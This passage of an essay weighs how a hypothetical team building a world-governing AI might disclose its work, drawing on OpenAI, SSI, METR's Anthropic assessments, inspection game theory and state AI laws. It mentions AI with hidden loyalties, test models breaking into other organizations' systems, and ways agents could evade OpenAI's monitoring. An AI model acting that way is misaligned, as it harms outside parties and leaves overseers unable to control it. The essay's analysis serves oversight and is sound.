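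In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released larger versions in stages and the complete weights that November. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the worry misplaced in retrospect. He also wrote that the company learned *iterative deployment* from the episode, its practice of releasing AI one level at a time so that society can adjust to each.

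OpenAI disclosed much less of the science behind GPT-4, released in 2023, than it had for earlier models. It sold access to the model, but its technical report omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. This time the company cited competition as well as safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, because both lead a company to withhold the same things.

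In 2025, OpenAI moved partly back toward openness. In February, Altman told Reddit users that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights (Willison 2025). In August, it released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2, but kept its strongest models closed.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI could have tested whether a developer must keep a promise of openness that it made when it was small. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that his lawyer argued OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves while breaking the founding charter's requirement to open-source the technology. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 after two hours of deliberation. However, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman,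 2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits.

In his statement of principles, Altman promises that OpenAI will be open about when, how and why its principles change. This is close to what Thompson called second-order publicity. If the founders had followed it in 2016, they would have published Sutskever's email themselves. Altman also writes that the company deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny", and OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* supports state laws on public reporting of risks and incidents.

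### A company with nothing to show

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two partners a month later. He said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until that was ready. The founders called this scaling "in peace". A company without customers doesn't have to rush out a new model whenever a competitor does. Competitors can't train their own models on the outputs of a model it hasn't released, but outsiders can't test that model either.

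According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) published no research in its first two years, and for most of that time its website offered little besides a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. In 2025 it still raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, with no product or revenue. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put its total funding at $7 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that SSI gained access to a new generation of chips in July 2026.

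SSI probably comes closest to the 500-person team in how little it discloses, though it does not say that its AI would govern anyone. It keeps secret its research, what its models can do and how close it is to its goal. But the public knows that it exists, what it wants to build, who runs it and where it gets its chips. It could hardly have raised billions of dollars otherwise. A separate company that hid its existence would have to find money and chips some other way, while the 500-person team can use those of the company it works in.

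Sutskever has since become less sure that the public should see nothing until the end. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said he now attached more importance to releasing AI gradually and in advance. He thought people needed to see a much more powerful AI because they find it hard to imagine one. He predicted that governments and the public would then want to act, and that competing companies would become far more cautious and start working together on safety. He still saw merit in going straight for superintelligence, but expected even that route to end in a gradual release.

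If he is right, a demonstration can convince people that an AI is powerful in a way that no published document can. But it would help the 500-person team less than it might help SSI, because it wouldn't show that the team's AI was impartial. It could also frighten a government, which would then be more likely to attempt a seizure.

In August 2026 Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, which had invested in SSI, wrote that he had just gained access to the most important model of the year. He didn't name it, but observers inferred from this and other rumours that it was SSI's and that the company might soon show it. No release appears to have followed. If they were right about whose model it was, an investor was trying it out before the public knew it existed.

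### Published goals and unreleased models

Companies that sell their AI disclose more about its goals. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, a long document on how its Claude models should think and behave, which it also uses to train them. The constitution tells Claude to put human oversight of AI first for now. It also tells Claude to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, and to treat concealment as one sign that a bid for power is illegitimate. A model trained successfully on this document would presumably refuse to work for the 500-person team.

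OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it reorganized in October 2026. The revised version puts faithfulness to human intent first, within limits that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. A world-governing AI would be very different from the AIs that either document describes.

A published constitution is reassuring only about the models it covers. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models, which ordinary customers can use, and has said that some of its specialized models don't fully fit it. Unreleased models are often early versions of future products, and the company may well train them on the same text, but outsiders can't confirm this. A company could train an internal model towards quite different goals, and its published constitution would still be accurate.

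Outsiders can also notice odd behaviour in a released model, as they did with Grok. Such behaviour in a model restricted to the company's staff would become public only if an employee noticed it and was willing to talk about it.

A published document is more useful to critics if it explains what the company was trying to achieve. The Interconnects essay *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks* describes Anthropic's constitution as the narrower document, which shows some facts about the model, while OpenAI's Model Spec shows more of the company's intentions and so invites criticism of them. The comparison fits Anthropic's older constitution, a list of principles, better than the January 2026 version, which gives reasons. If an AI that was claimed to be impartial had a hidden preference for its makers, outsiders would need to know what the makers intended to tell whether the AI was faulty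 or the plan was bad.

Neither document establishes what the people at a company want. Amodei's defence of democratic processes was a reply to an Axios report of November 2026 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases it should. He called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and Axios stood by its report. Holding such an opinion is very different from working on a project to carry it out. Amodei's denial is weak evidence, since he would have had to issue it whether or not it was true. The constitution is slightly better evidence, because employees who found their company training an AI to rule could cite the published text to show what the company had promised.

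### Abilities and progress

The public usually can't use the laboratories' most capable models. Sometimes a company reveals what such a model has done before it reveals the model. On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on some of the newest encryption methods. Outsiders, including competitors, could infer that the company had an AI able to do original work in advanced mathematics.

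Outsiders cannot easily find out how long a laboratory keeps a model internal before releasing it. Kokotajlo guesses three to nine months, and companies have a motive to prevent outsiders from measuring the delay. If a laboratory gave the exact date of a discovery made by a model, rivals would learn that it had a model of that strength by then. By comparing that date with the model's release date, they could work out how far they and the public usually lag behind the laboratory.

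Governments now also delay public access to some AI models. *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 after a preview limited to "trusted partners". The US government had requested the restriction to allow time to assess the model's abilities. It had earlier asked Anthropic to limit access to two of its models because of their skill at hacking. In these cases, the government and a few chosen companies knew what the AI could do before the public did.

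The gap between released and internal models matters for any agreement on restraint. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. If the limit applied only to released models, a company could comply while using a far stronger AI internally, perhaps to build the next one. For the agreement to work, competitors or an inspector would have to see the internal models. Fudenberg and Koh's model leads to the same conclusion.

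In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. METR, which had seen internal data, had published its own estimate of the acceleration a few days earlier.

A securities filing is harder to dismiss than an ordinary announcement. A company selling shares may want to look fast, but American law punishes it for misleading buyers. Still, readers learned only that the company had passed a threshold it had set itself, not how far past it was or which abilities had put it there. Crawford and Sobel's result suggests that this may be about as much as a company can credibly convey when its interests differ from its readers'. Such an announcement also gives rivals no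 technical help, though it may well prompt them to hurry.

The same law could apply to the 500-person team if its company sold shares to the public. A plan to put an AI in charge of the world would certainly affect the shares' value, so the team's lawyers might have to choose between revealing it in the filing and committing a serious offence. A privately owned company like SSI doesn't have to make such a filing, and can tell its investors things it tells nobody else.

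### Announcing a secret

In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government, consulted it about what to reveal and when, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

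They did say enough for people to protect themselves. The weaknesses have always been in the mathematics, so repairing one company's software would not remove them. They don't affect the new *post-quantum* standards, which engineers designed to withstand future quantum computers, so everyone should move to those. Both companies brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

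In Pozen's terms, this is a shallow secret. The public knows the findings exist, who has them, roughly what they concern and why the companies are hiding the rest, so it can argue about whether they should. The 500-person team could describe its secrets the same way, as in the table of announcements that would satisfy Thompson.

But the week before the statement shows how badly such an announcement can go. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes what happened. Anthropic's attack on the newer encryption methods came on Monday, and independent cryptographers judged it impractical. On Wednesday the National Security Agency cited private warnings from AI companies and called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, while a separate government statement that day said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Even security experts struggled to tell how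 serious the problem was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and security companies' shares soared. By Saturday an official was telling people they didn't need to hoard food.

People who know that a secret exists but can't examine it will guess at what it is. In this case, the guesses cost some investors a lot of money. If the 500-person team announced that it wanted to govern the world but refused to say how far it had got, some governments would assume that the launch was days away. Anthropic and OpenAI could calm people partly because the White House backed their statement, but the team would have nobody comparable to vouch for it.

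The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that responsible disclosure of discoveries is essential, especially when defenders need time to assess and repair a weakness. But she thought slowing the research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, since nobody can assume that mathematics will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser helped found a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in more cryptography. But her argument fits the facts, because two laboratories had found weaknesses separately and a third could do the same.

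Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement in support of continuing the research. They did not mention that she also attributes the strength of modern cryptography largely to decades of open inquiry and independent review, a view that is harder to reconcile with withholding the finding. Independent cryptographers can't review it, so for now they have to accept the companies' and the government's account of how bad it is.

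Most people can accept that, because the warning came with a remedy. A bank can replace an old encryption standard without knowing how to break it. If the 500-person team announced its project but withheld the evidence about its AI's goals, outsiders would have no comparable way to protect themselves, except by stopping the launch.

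## Partial disclosure: showing some things to some people

The 500-person team could publish the rules its AI is meant to follow, let a few inspectors test the AI, and show its code to nobody. This mixture would resolve the conflict between secrecy and openness if it convinced outsiders without giving thieves, rivals or hostile governments anything they could use.

### Which kinds of openness help

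Bostrom closes his article on openness by judging each kind separately. He is most confident that developers should share what they know about the risks of advanced AI and ways of controlling it. A careless rival that copied these methods would become less dangerous. He also generally welcomes openness about values, goals and governance, because it helps projects whose goals appeal to many people and gives rivals less reason to cut corners if they expect to benefit from another project's success. He suggests that developers strengthen this effect by owning shares in one another.

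Bostrom's other judgments follow from his worries about racing. He thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects, and that openness about science and source code is dangerous mainly in the final stage. A project could start open and close later, as OpenAI did. But he points out that a project that keeps this option can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

A developer might also reveal its AI's capabilities only to people it expects to be constructive. Bostrom describes a disagreement about who those people are. Some would prefer experts and officials, and point to genetically modified crops in Europe, where they think public debate held back a useful technology. Supporters of direct democracy reply that programmers, executives and officials have narrow interests of their own. The developer would find it hard to justify excluding the public as unconstructive, because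 its AI would govern the public too.

Bostrom adds that all these judgments can guide a project only to the extent that it can be open about one thing without revealing much about another.

### Goals and evidence about goals

The team could publish its AI's goals and rules without helping anyone steal the AI. It would be much harder to show that the trained AI follows those rules without revealing other parts of the project.

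One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning goals or behaviour that their makers did not intend. It argues that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that Anthropic's training methods probably didn't give them hidden bad goals, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from faults it already knows about. To check these claims, a reader would need capability test results, training details, and a description of the safeguards, including their gaps. But competitors could use the training details, and a disloyal employee could use the gaps. Anthropic published the report with some passages removed.

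Some of the evidence about the AI's goals is therefore also information about capabilities and methods that Bostrom would handle carefully. Inspectors can test an AI without taking a copy of it, but they could do more damage if they needed to see more of it.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Governments face the same problem when they try to limit weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states spend so much on arms when they could all be richer if they agreed to spend less. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain it, because a state can show that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

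In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. Let *τ* be the chance that the watching state detects an attempt to arm in any one period. Arming costs *K* and succeeds in that period with probability *λ*. Success is worth *W* to the arming state, while the collapse of the agreement is worth *V*. The agreement creates a surplus *S* over having no agreement, and *δ* is the weight that states give to the next period compared with this one. The watching state can offer enough to prevent cheating if

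*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *K*.

The right side is what the arming state expects to gain by cheating. The left side is the reward it could lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because it succeeds or because the watching state notices a failed attempt. This sets a minimum level of inspection, *τ*ₘᵢₙ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

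The agreement must also be safe for the state that admits inspectors. Let *T* be the agreement's total value to both sides, *A*(*τ*) what the watching state could get by attacking with the help of what it has learned, and *B* what the arming state could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming. The agreement can satisfy both only if

*A*(*τ*) + *B* ≤ *T*.

As inspections become more revealing, *A*(*τ*) rises, so this security requirement sets a maximum, *τ*ₘₐₓ. If the watching state can't see enough without inspectors, an agreement is possible only when *τ*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *τ*ₘₐₓ. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

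Iraq shows what can happen when no level of inspection can both reassure the inspecting state and keep the inspected state safe. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to make sure Germany stayed weaker. The great powers did limit battleship building, which spies could monitor without inspections.

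How much an inspection reveals depends largely on what other secrets are kept in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning existing material into bombs. Inspectors could enforce the first by visiting a few large plants, but to enforce the second they might have to search many military bases, where they would see much else.

The team has an extreme form of this problem, because the weights contain both the AI's goals and its abilities, and are also what a thief would steal. Coe and Vaynman also assume that inspectors with enough access could detect any arming. They contrast arming with a state's resolve, which is inherently hard to observe. An AI's goals are more like resolve, since even someone with all the weights can't yet reliably tell from them what the AI would do in power.

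The seizure calculation shows how an inspection could help or harm the team. With the earlier values, a government tries to seize the project if *w*(1 − 0.8*q*) is more than 0.1, where *q* is its trust in the project and *w* is its chance of succeeding if it tries. Passing an inspection raises *q*, but the government may also learn where the machines are and who runs them, which raises *w*. Suppose *q* starts at 70% and *w* at 25%, and 95% of impartial systems pass each inspection in the table. The values of *w* and the pass rates for partial systems are invented.

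| What the government's inspectors see | Partial systems that pass | *q* after a pass | *w* after the inspection | *w*(1 − 0.8*q*) | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules and interviews with staff | 90% | 71% | 25% | 0.11 | Attacks |
| Tests of the AI on machines the team controls | 30% | 88% | 30% | 0.09 | Leaves the project alone |
| Weights, training records and the data centre | 5% | 98% | 55% | 0.12 | Attacks |

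Only the tests on the team's own machines protect the project. If those tests had raised *w* to 35% instead of 30%, none of the three inspections would protect it. Once *w* is above 50%, this government would attack even if it trusted the team completely, because it prefers its own rule to an honest CEV. The team would do better with inspectors who have no army and who tell the government only whether the AI passed, but the government would then have to believe them.

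### Kokotajlo's proposals

In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo proposes a compromise. The public would know what the newest AIs can do and could criticize the people making decisions about them. Scientists could study the AIs, but terrorists would not get the weights. He wants company heads to promise publicly not to train human-level AI in secret, and he suggests company commitments and government rules that would make it hard to break this promise without being noticed.

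In one form of partial disclosure, a company whose AI reached an agreed score on certain tests would publish the best results from any of its models, released or not. The 500-person team would then have to tell rivals and governments that it had a working AI six months before it was ready to launch. They still couldn't learn from the scores whom the AI would serve.

A company would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model it still uses internally, so that they could look for faults and do safety research. They would not get the weights, but competitors could try to copy the model by distillation. Whatever that many people learn will probably leak. At Grimes's highest estimate of the exposure rate, the chance that a secret gets out within six months is 6% if 500 people know it and 72% if 10,500 do. The researchers might still miss a secret loyalty,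 since auditors who could only question a model have failed to detect even simple ones.

Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite comments. The arguments would do little to help competitors, but the evidence behind them might be useful to them. If a company removed that evidence, readers could still find mistakes in its reasoning but couldn't tell whether its facts were true.

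Finally, employees could criticize the safety case on social media without asking the company first. Someone might accidentally reveal a technical secret before the company could prevent it. This measure still seems to sacrifice the least secrecy of the four, because an engineer can write that the tests are inadequate without explaining how the AI works. It would achieve less in a project divided into compartments, where few employees know enough to judge the whole safety case.

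Kokotajlo accepts that these measures would let some bad actors learn things sooner, but expects them to put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the AIs. If that help cut the team's remaining safety work from six months to three, the team could lose six months of its nine-month lead and still finish in time. But he has no measurement of how much work outsiders would save, and they might save little if they can only question the AI.

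He had already published a similar list in *Time* in October 2024 with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who disagreed with him about much else in AI. They wanted companies to tell the public when an important new capability first appeared in a laboratory, and to publish their safety cases and the goals and rules they train into their models. They also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers. An employee could then safely take what she knows to an official, who would decide what everyone else learns. She would have less need to post it online, so whistleblower protection risks fewer leaks than a general right to criticize in public.

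### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried showing evidence to a small audience. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's view of the company's argument about misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

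The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, and can't check the examples that changed the reviewers' minds.

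Inspectors could not give the 500-person team a favourable verdict on the same grounds, because an AI that can govern the world is not too weak to do harm. They would have to rely on evidence about the AI's goals and on the safeguards, where Jurkovic and colleagues found Anthropic's case weakest.

METR's next assessment used much more inside information. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. They saw training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they neither asked for nor received a chance to use those models. Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024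 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to give its main conclusions and to say where they depended on something it couldn't show, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

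Readers can check some of the argument. METR estimated that Anthropic's score on a combination of many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that someone who looked only at released models could still argue for a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. But Anthropic removed METR's analysis of what might slow progress, so readers can't tell how long the faster pace is likely to last.

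Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputed the 80% figure without inside data. In his model, progress depends on researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power, and he calculated that counting this extra computing power separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Outsiders can test his reasoning, but they don't know whether the inside data would contradict it.

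METR's access exposed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report that outsiders could not have found. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that estimate but suggested a much smaller number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

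Preparing for an inspection can also reveal faults. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 test records found three cases in which the company's models had broken into other organizations' systems. While collecting records to share with METR, the company noticed some that the search had missed, and these led to a fourth case. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In October 2026, after testing OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported several ways the company's agents could avoid it. These are small examples of how outsiders can help with safety work, and neither company had to publish its weights or methods to get that help.

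Anthropic's reason for the redactions is harder to judge. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, conceded that the redactions let outsiders verify less of METR's work, but said they protected business secrets that might help competitors speed up. He may well be right, since a list of what had sped up research at a leading company would help its competitors. But a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same explanation, and only METR and Anthropic know what the missing passages contain.

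### Reports that only officials read

Some American states now require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law exempts the incident reports and these summaries from public-records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on the incidents, without naming the companies. Officials may therefore learn about the risks of a model that the public has never heard of.

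To protect trade secrets and security, companies may black out parts of the documents they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. This is a limited form of second-order publicity.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

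These laws are poorly suited to the 500-person team's plan. California defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths, injuries and property damage, and by how the AI causes them, such as by escaping its developer's control. An AI that took power peacefully on its makers' orders might do none of these things, so the company's lawyers could argue that the company had nothing to report. The team could also finish its six months of safety work and launch between two annual audits. A fine of $1 million would not deter a group that expected to govern the world, and no state could collect it if the AI then stopped enforcing that state's laws.

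Confidential reports also put the officials who receive them in a difficult position. A California official who learned of the project could do little alone to stop it, but passing the report to the federal government would alert the authority most able to seize the project. People outside the United States, whom the AI would also govern, have no right to see the report.

### When the team chooses the evidence

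In the earlier inspection example, the inspectors chose their own tests, and a pass raised outsiders' confidence from 70% to 88%. Suppose instead that the team chooses what the inspectors see and shows them the favourable results, so that 80% of partial systems pass instead of 30%. Of 1,000 teams, 665 with an impartial AI and 240 with a partial one would pass, so a pass would raise confidence only to about 73%. That is still too low to stop a government with a 25% chance of success from attacking.

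If a team chooses what to show inspectors, outsiders can't tell whether it has hidden anything. This hurts even an honest team, which would gain by letting the inspectors choose what to see.

Letting the team choose also makes deliberate cheating even harder to catch than honest mistakes. Suppose 95 of the 100 dishonest teams pass, but only 30 of the 200 mistaken ones. A pass then raises confidence that the AI is impartial to 84%, but it also raises the chance that the team is deliberately cheating from 10% to 12%, because the inspection screens out most of the mistaken teams and few of the dishonest ones.

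Inspectors can prevent much of this selection by checking a random sample. Suppose the team has a million records of how its AI behaved in tests, and 1% of them show it favouring its makers. Inspectors who read 300 records chosen at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these. If the team chooses the 300, they may find none. Inspectors see the same small fraction of the records either way, so the team gives up little secrecy by allowing random selection. But the inspectors need to know that the million records are complete, and Anthropic's first search shows that a company can overlook relevant records even when it wants to find them.

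Anthropic could refuse METR's individual requests during the November assessment, though METR received more than it had expected. The later redactions kept evidence from everyone else that METR could take into account in its conclusions, so other readers had to decide how far to trust METR.

### Who chooses the inspectors

Some critics think this trust is misplaced. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

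METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment. But on its website, METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessments, and says they have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. An evaluator that offended all of these companies might lose the access it needs to do its work.

Still, METR has criticized Anthropic publicly. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that showed little about the overall risk. The October and November reviews were also critical. This is evidence of some independence, although readers can't know what METR might have written if it had no access to lose.

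The terms of METR's work have also changed. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* records that in METR's pilot assessment of four companies, each company could approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that since 15 October 2026, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Amodei had proposed this arrangement in September and compared it to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. However, a bank can't send its supervisors away, because their authority comes from the law.

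A government could give the team's inspectors that kind of authority, but it might choose people who would help it take over the project. The team might also win the inspectors over by offering them jobs or by working beside them for months. Captured inspectors can be worse than none, because people who still trust them may stop looking for faults. If the inspectors would pass every system, the chance that the AI is impartial is still 70% after a pass, but those people will believe it is 88%.

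Foreign governments would have reason to suspect this. Suppose one of them thinks there is an 80% chance that the inspectors would pass anything and a 20% chance that they are honest. The inspectors' approval would raise that government's confidence from 70% to only 73%, the same as if the team had picked the evidence. Even independent inspectors may fail to persuade a government that has made up its mind. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no evidence of revived weapons programmes, but the United States invaded in March 2003.

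The team could let several rival governments each send inspectors, as in MIRI's proposed treaty, so that no government had to trust another's inspectors. But each government would then have people inside the project who might steal the weights or plan a seizure. Countries too weak to demand a place would have to rely on other countries' inspectors. If American and Chinese inspectors both approved the AI, Brazil could be fairly sure that it did not secretly serve only one of those two governments, but it might still serve both.

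## Delayed disclosure: promising to reveal later

The 500-person team could also share its secrets with everyone but control the timing. It could publish its early work and stop publishing before the final stage, keep its work secret until shortly before launch, or tell the world only after the AI has taken charge. Under each schedule, outsiders would have to trust the team to behave well while its work was secret.

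### Open early and closed near the end

A team that published for years and stopped near the end would get outside feedback and recruits while openness carried little risk, and would hide its methods when they had become most useful to a careless rival. But many people favour openness because they hope it will stop a small group from keeping the benefits of advanced AI to itself. Bostrom points out that openness a team can withdraw is not a credible promise to share those benefits.

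Bostrom suggests that openness could become hard to reverse if researchers came to see it as normal, or if a developer made commitments that it could not easily escape. Rivals could then believe the promise, but the developer would also have to keep publishing during the last six months of its project, when publishing would do the most harm.

The team might avoid this problem by binding itself to share the benefits but not the methods, perhaps through the shared ownership that Bostrom recommends. However, nobody knows what shares would be worth under a new world government.

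Bostrom also notes that it may be easier to go from closed to open than the other way. Nobody can take back a published method, so a team that starts closed keeps more options. Outsiders would then have to trust the team to open up at the right time.

Early openness would also let outsiders study only early versions of the AI. They could learn what to ask about the methods, but the last few months of training, after the team had stopped publishing, could change the goals of the AI that is meant to govern them.

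### Closed until just before launch

If the team stays closed until shortly before launch, outsiders can examine the finished AI, but they may not have enough time. Suppose the team discloses its project *t* months after the AI first works, and its nearest rival then works *r* times as fast as before. The rival was nine months behind, so it has 9 − *t* months of work left at its old speed. Outsiders therefore have at most (9 − *t*)/*r* months to examine the AI before the rival catches up.

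| When the team discloses | Time for outsiders if the rival does not speed up | Time if the rival works 1.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the AI works | 9 months | 6 months |
| Halfway through the safety work | 6 months | 4 months |
| When the safety work is finished | 3 months | 2 months |

METR's assessment of Anthropic's rate of progress took eleven weeks, even with inside data. Inspectors would probably need longer to judge whether an AI would govern the world fairly. If the team waited to disclose until it had finished its safety work, and the rival sped up, inspectors would have only two months.

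Public decisions take even longer. Delegates signed the United States Constitution in September 1787, and the ninth state approved it nine months later, in June 1788. To give the whole world the same nine months that about four million Americans had, the team would have to disclose the project on the day its AI first worked, and the rival would have to keep working at its old speed.

Late disclosure also benefits the team by giving governments less time to prepare a seizure. In the earlier calculation, a government with a 20% chance of success and 50% trust in the team attacks, because *w*(1 − *qc*) is 0.12, which is more than the *k* of 0.1. If short notice cuts its chance of success to 15%, *w*(1 − *qc*) falls to 0.09 and the government leaves the project alone. It trusts the team no more than before, though with more time it might have sent inspectors and found out whether it should.

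Even if the team promised to wait as long as the inspectors needed, the inspectors would know that the rival was getting closer to finishing its own AI. Towards the end, they would be choosing between the team's AI, which they had half examined, and the rival's, which they had not examined at all. They might then approve the team's AI when they would otherwise have sent it back.

### Closed until after launch

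Thompson defended temporary secrecy in cases such as police raids, where courts can still punish or compensate people afterwards and legislatures can change the rules. Once an AI governs the world, there may be nobody able to do any of this. If the AI secretly serves its makers, courts and legislatures will have only the powers it allows them. If it is impartial, it might let a court try its makers for deceiving the world. The threat of a later trial would therefore deter a team that built an impartial AI more than a team whose AI secretly served it, although the second team most needs deterring.

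The team could try to make the launch reversible, for example by designing the AI to govern for a year, hold a worldwide vote, and step down if it lost. This would answer much of the objection, but outsiders would have to know beforehand that the AI would step down, which is as hard to check as its impartiality. A biased AI would also have had a year to influence what voters read. Even an honest AI could not easily restore the old world, since by then armies might have disbanded and governments might have lost their staff.

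### Committing to a hidden text

The team could also try to bind itself in advance with a *cryptographic commitment*, which lets people fix a statement now and reveal it later. Scientists once used anagrams for this purpose. In 1610 Galileo sent colleagues a jumble of letters so that he could later prove what he had already seen through his telescope. The letters spelled a Latin sentence saying that he had observed the highest planet to be triple. This was Saturn, whose rings looked to him like two companions. Johannes Kepler rearranged the same letters into a line about two moons of Mars. The anagram hid Galileo's message but did not commit him to it, because the same letters could spell a different one.

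Modern commitments use a *hash function*, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The team would take the following steps.

1. It writes its goal document *D* and picks a long random number *x*.
2. It calculates *c* = *H*(*x*, *D*), where *H* is the hash function, and publishes *c*.
3. Later it publishes *x* and *D*. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and compare the result with *c*.

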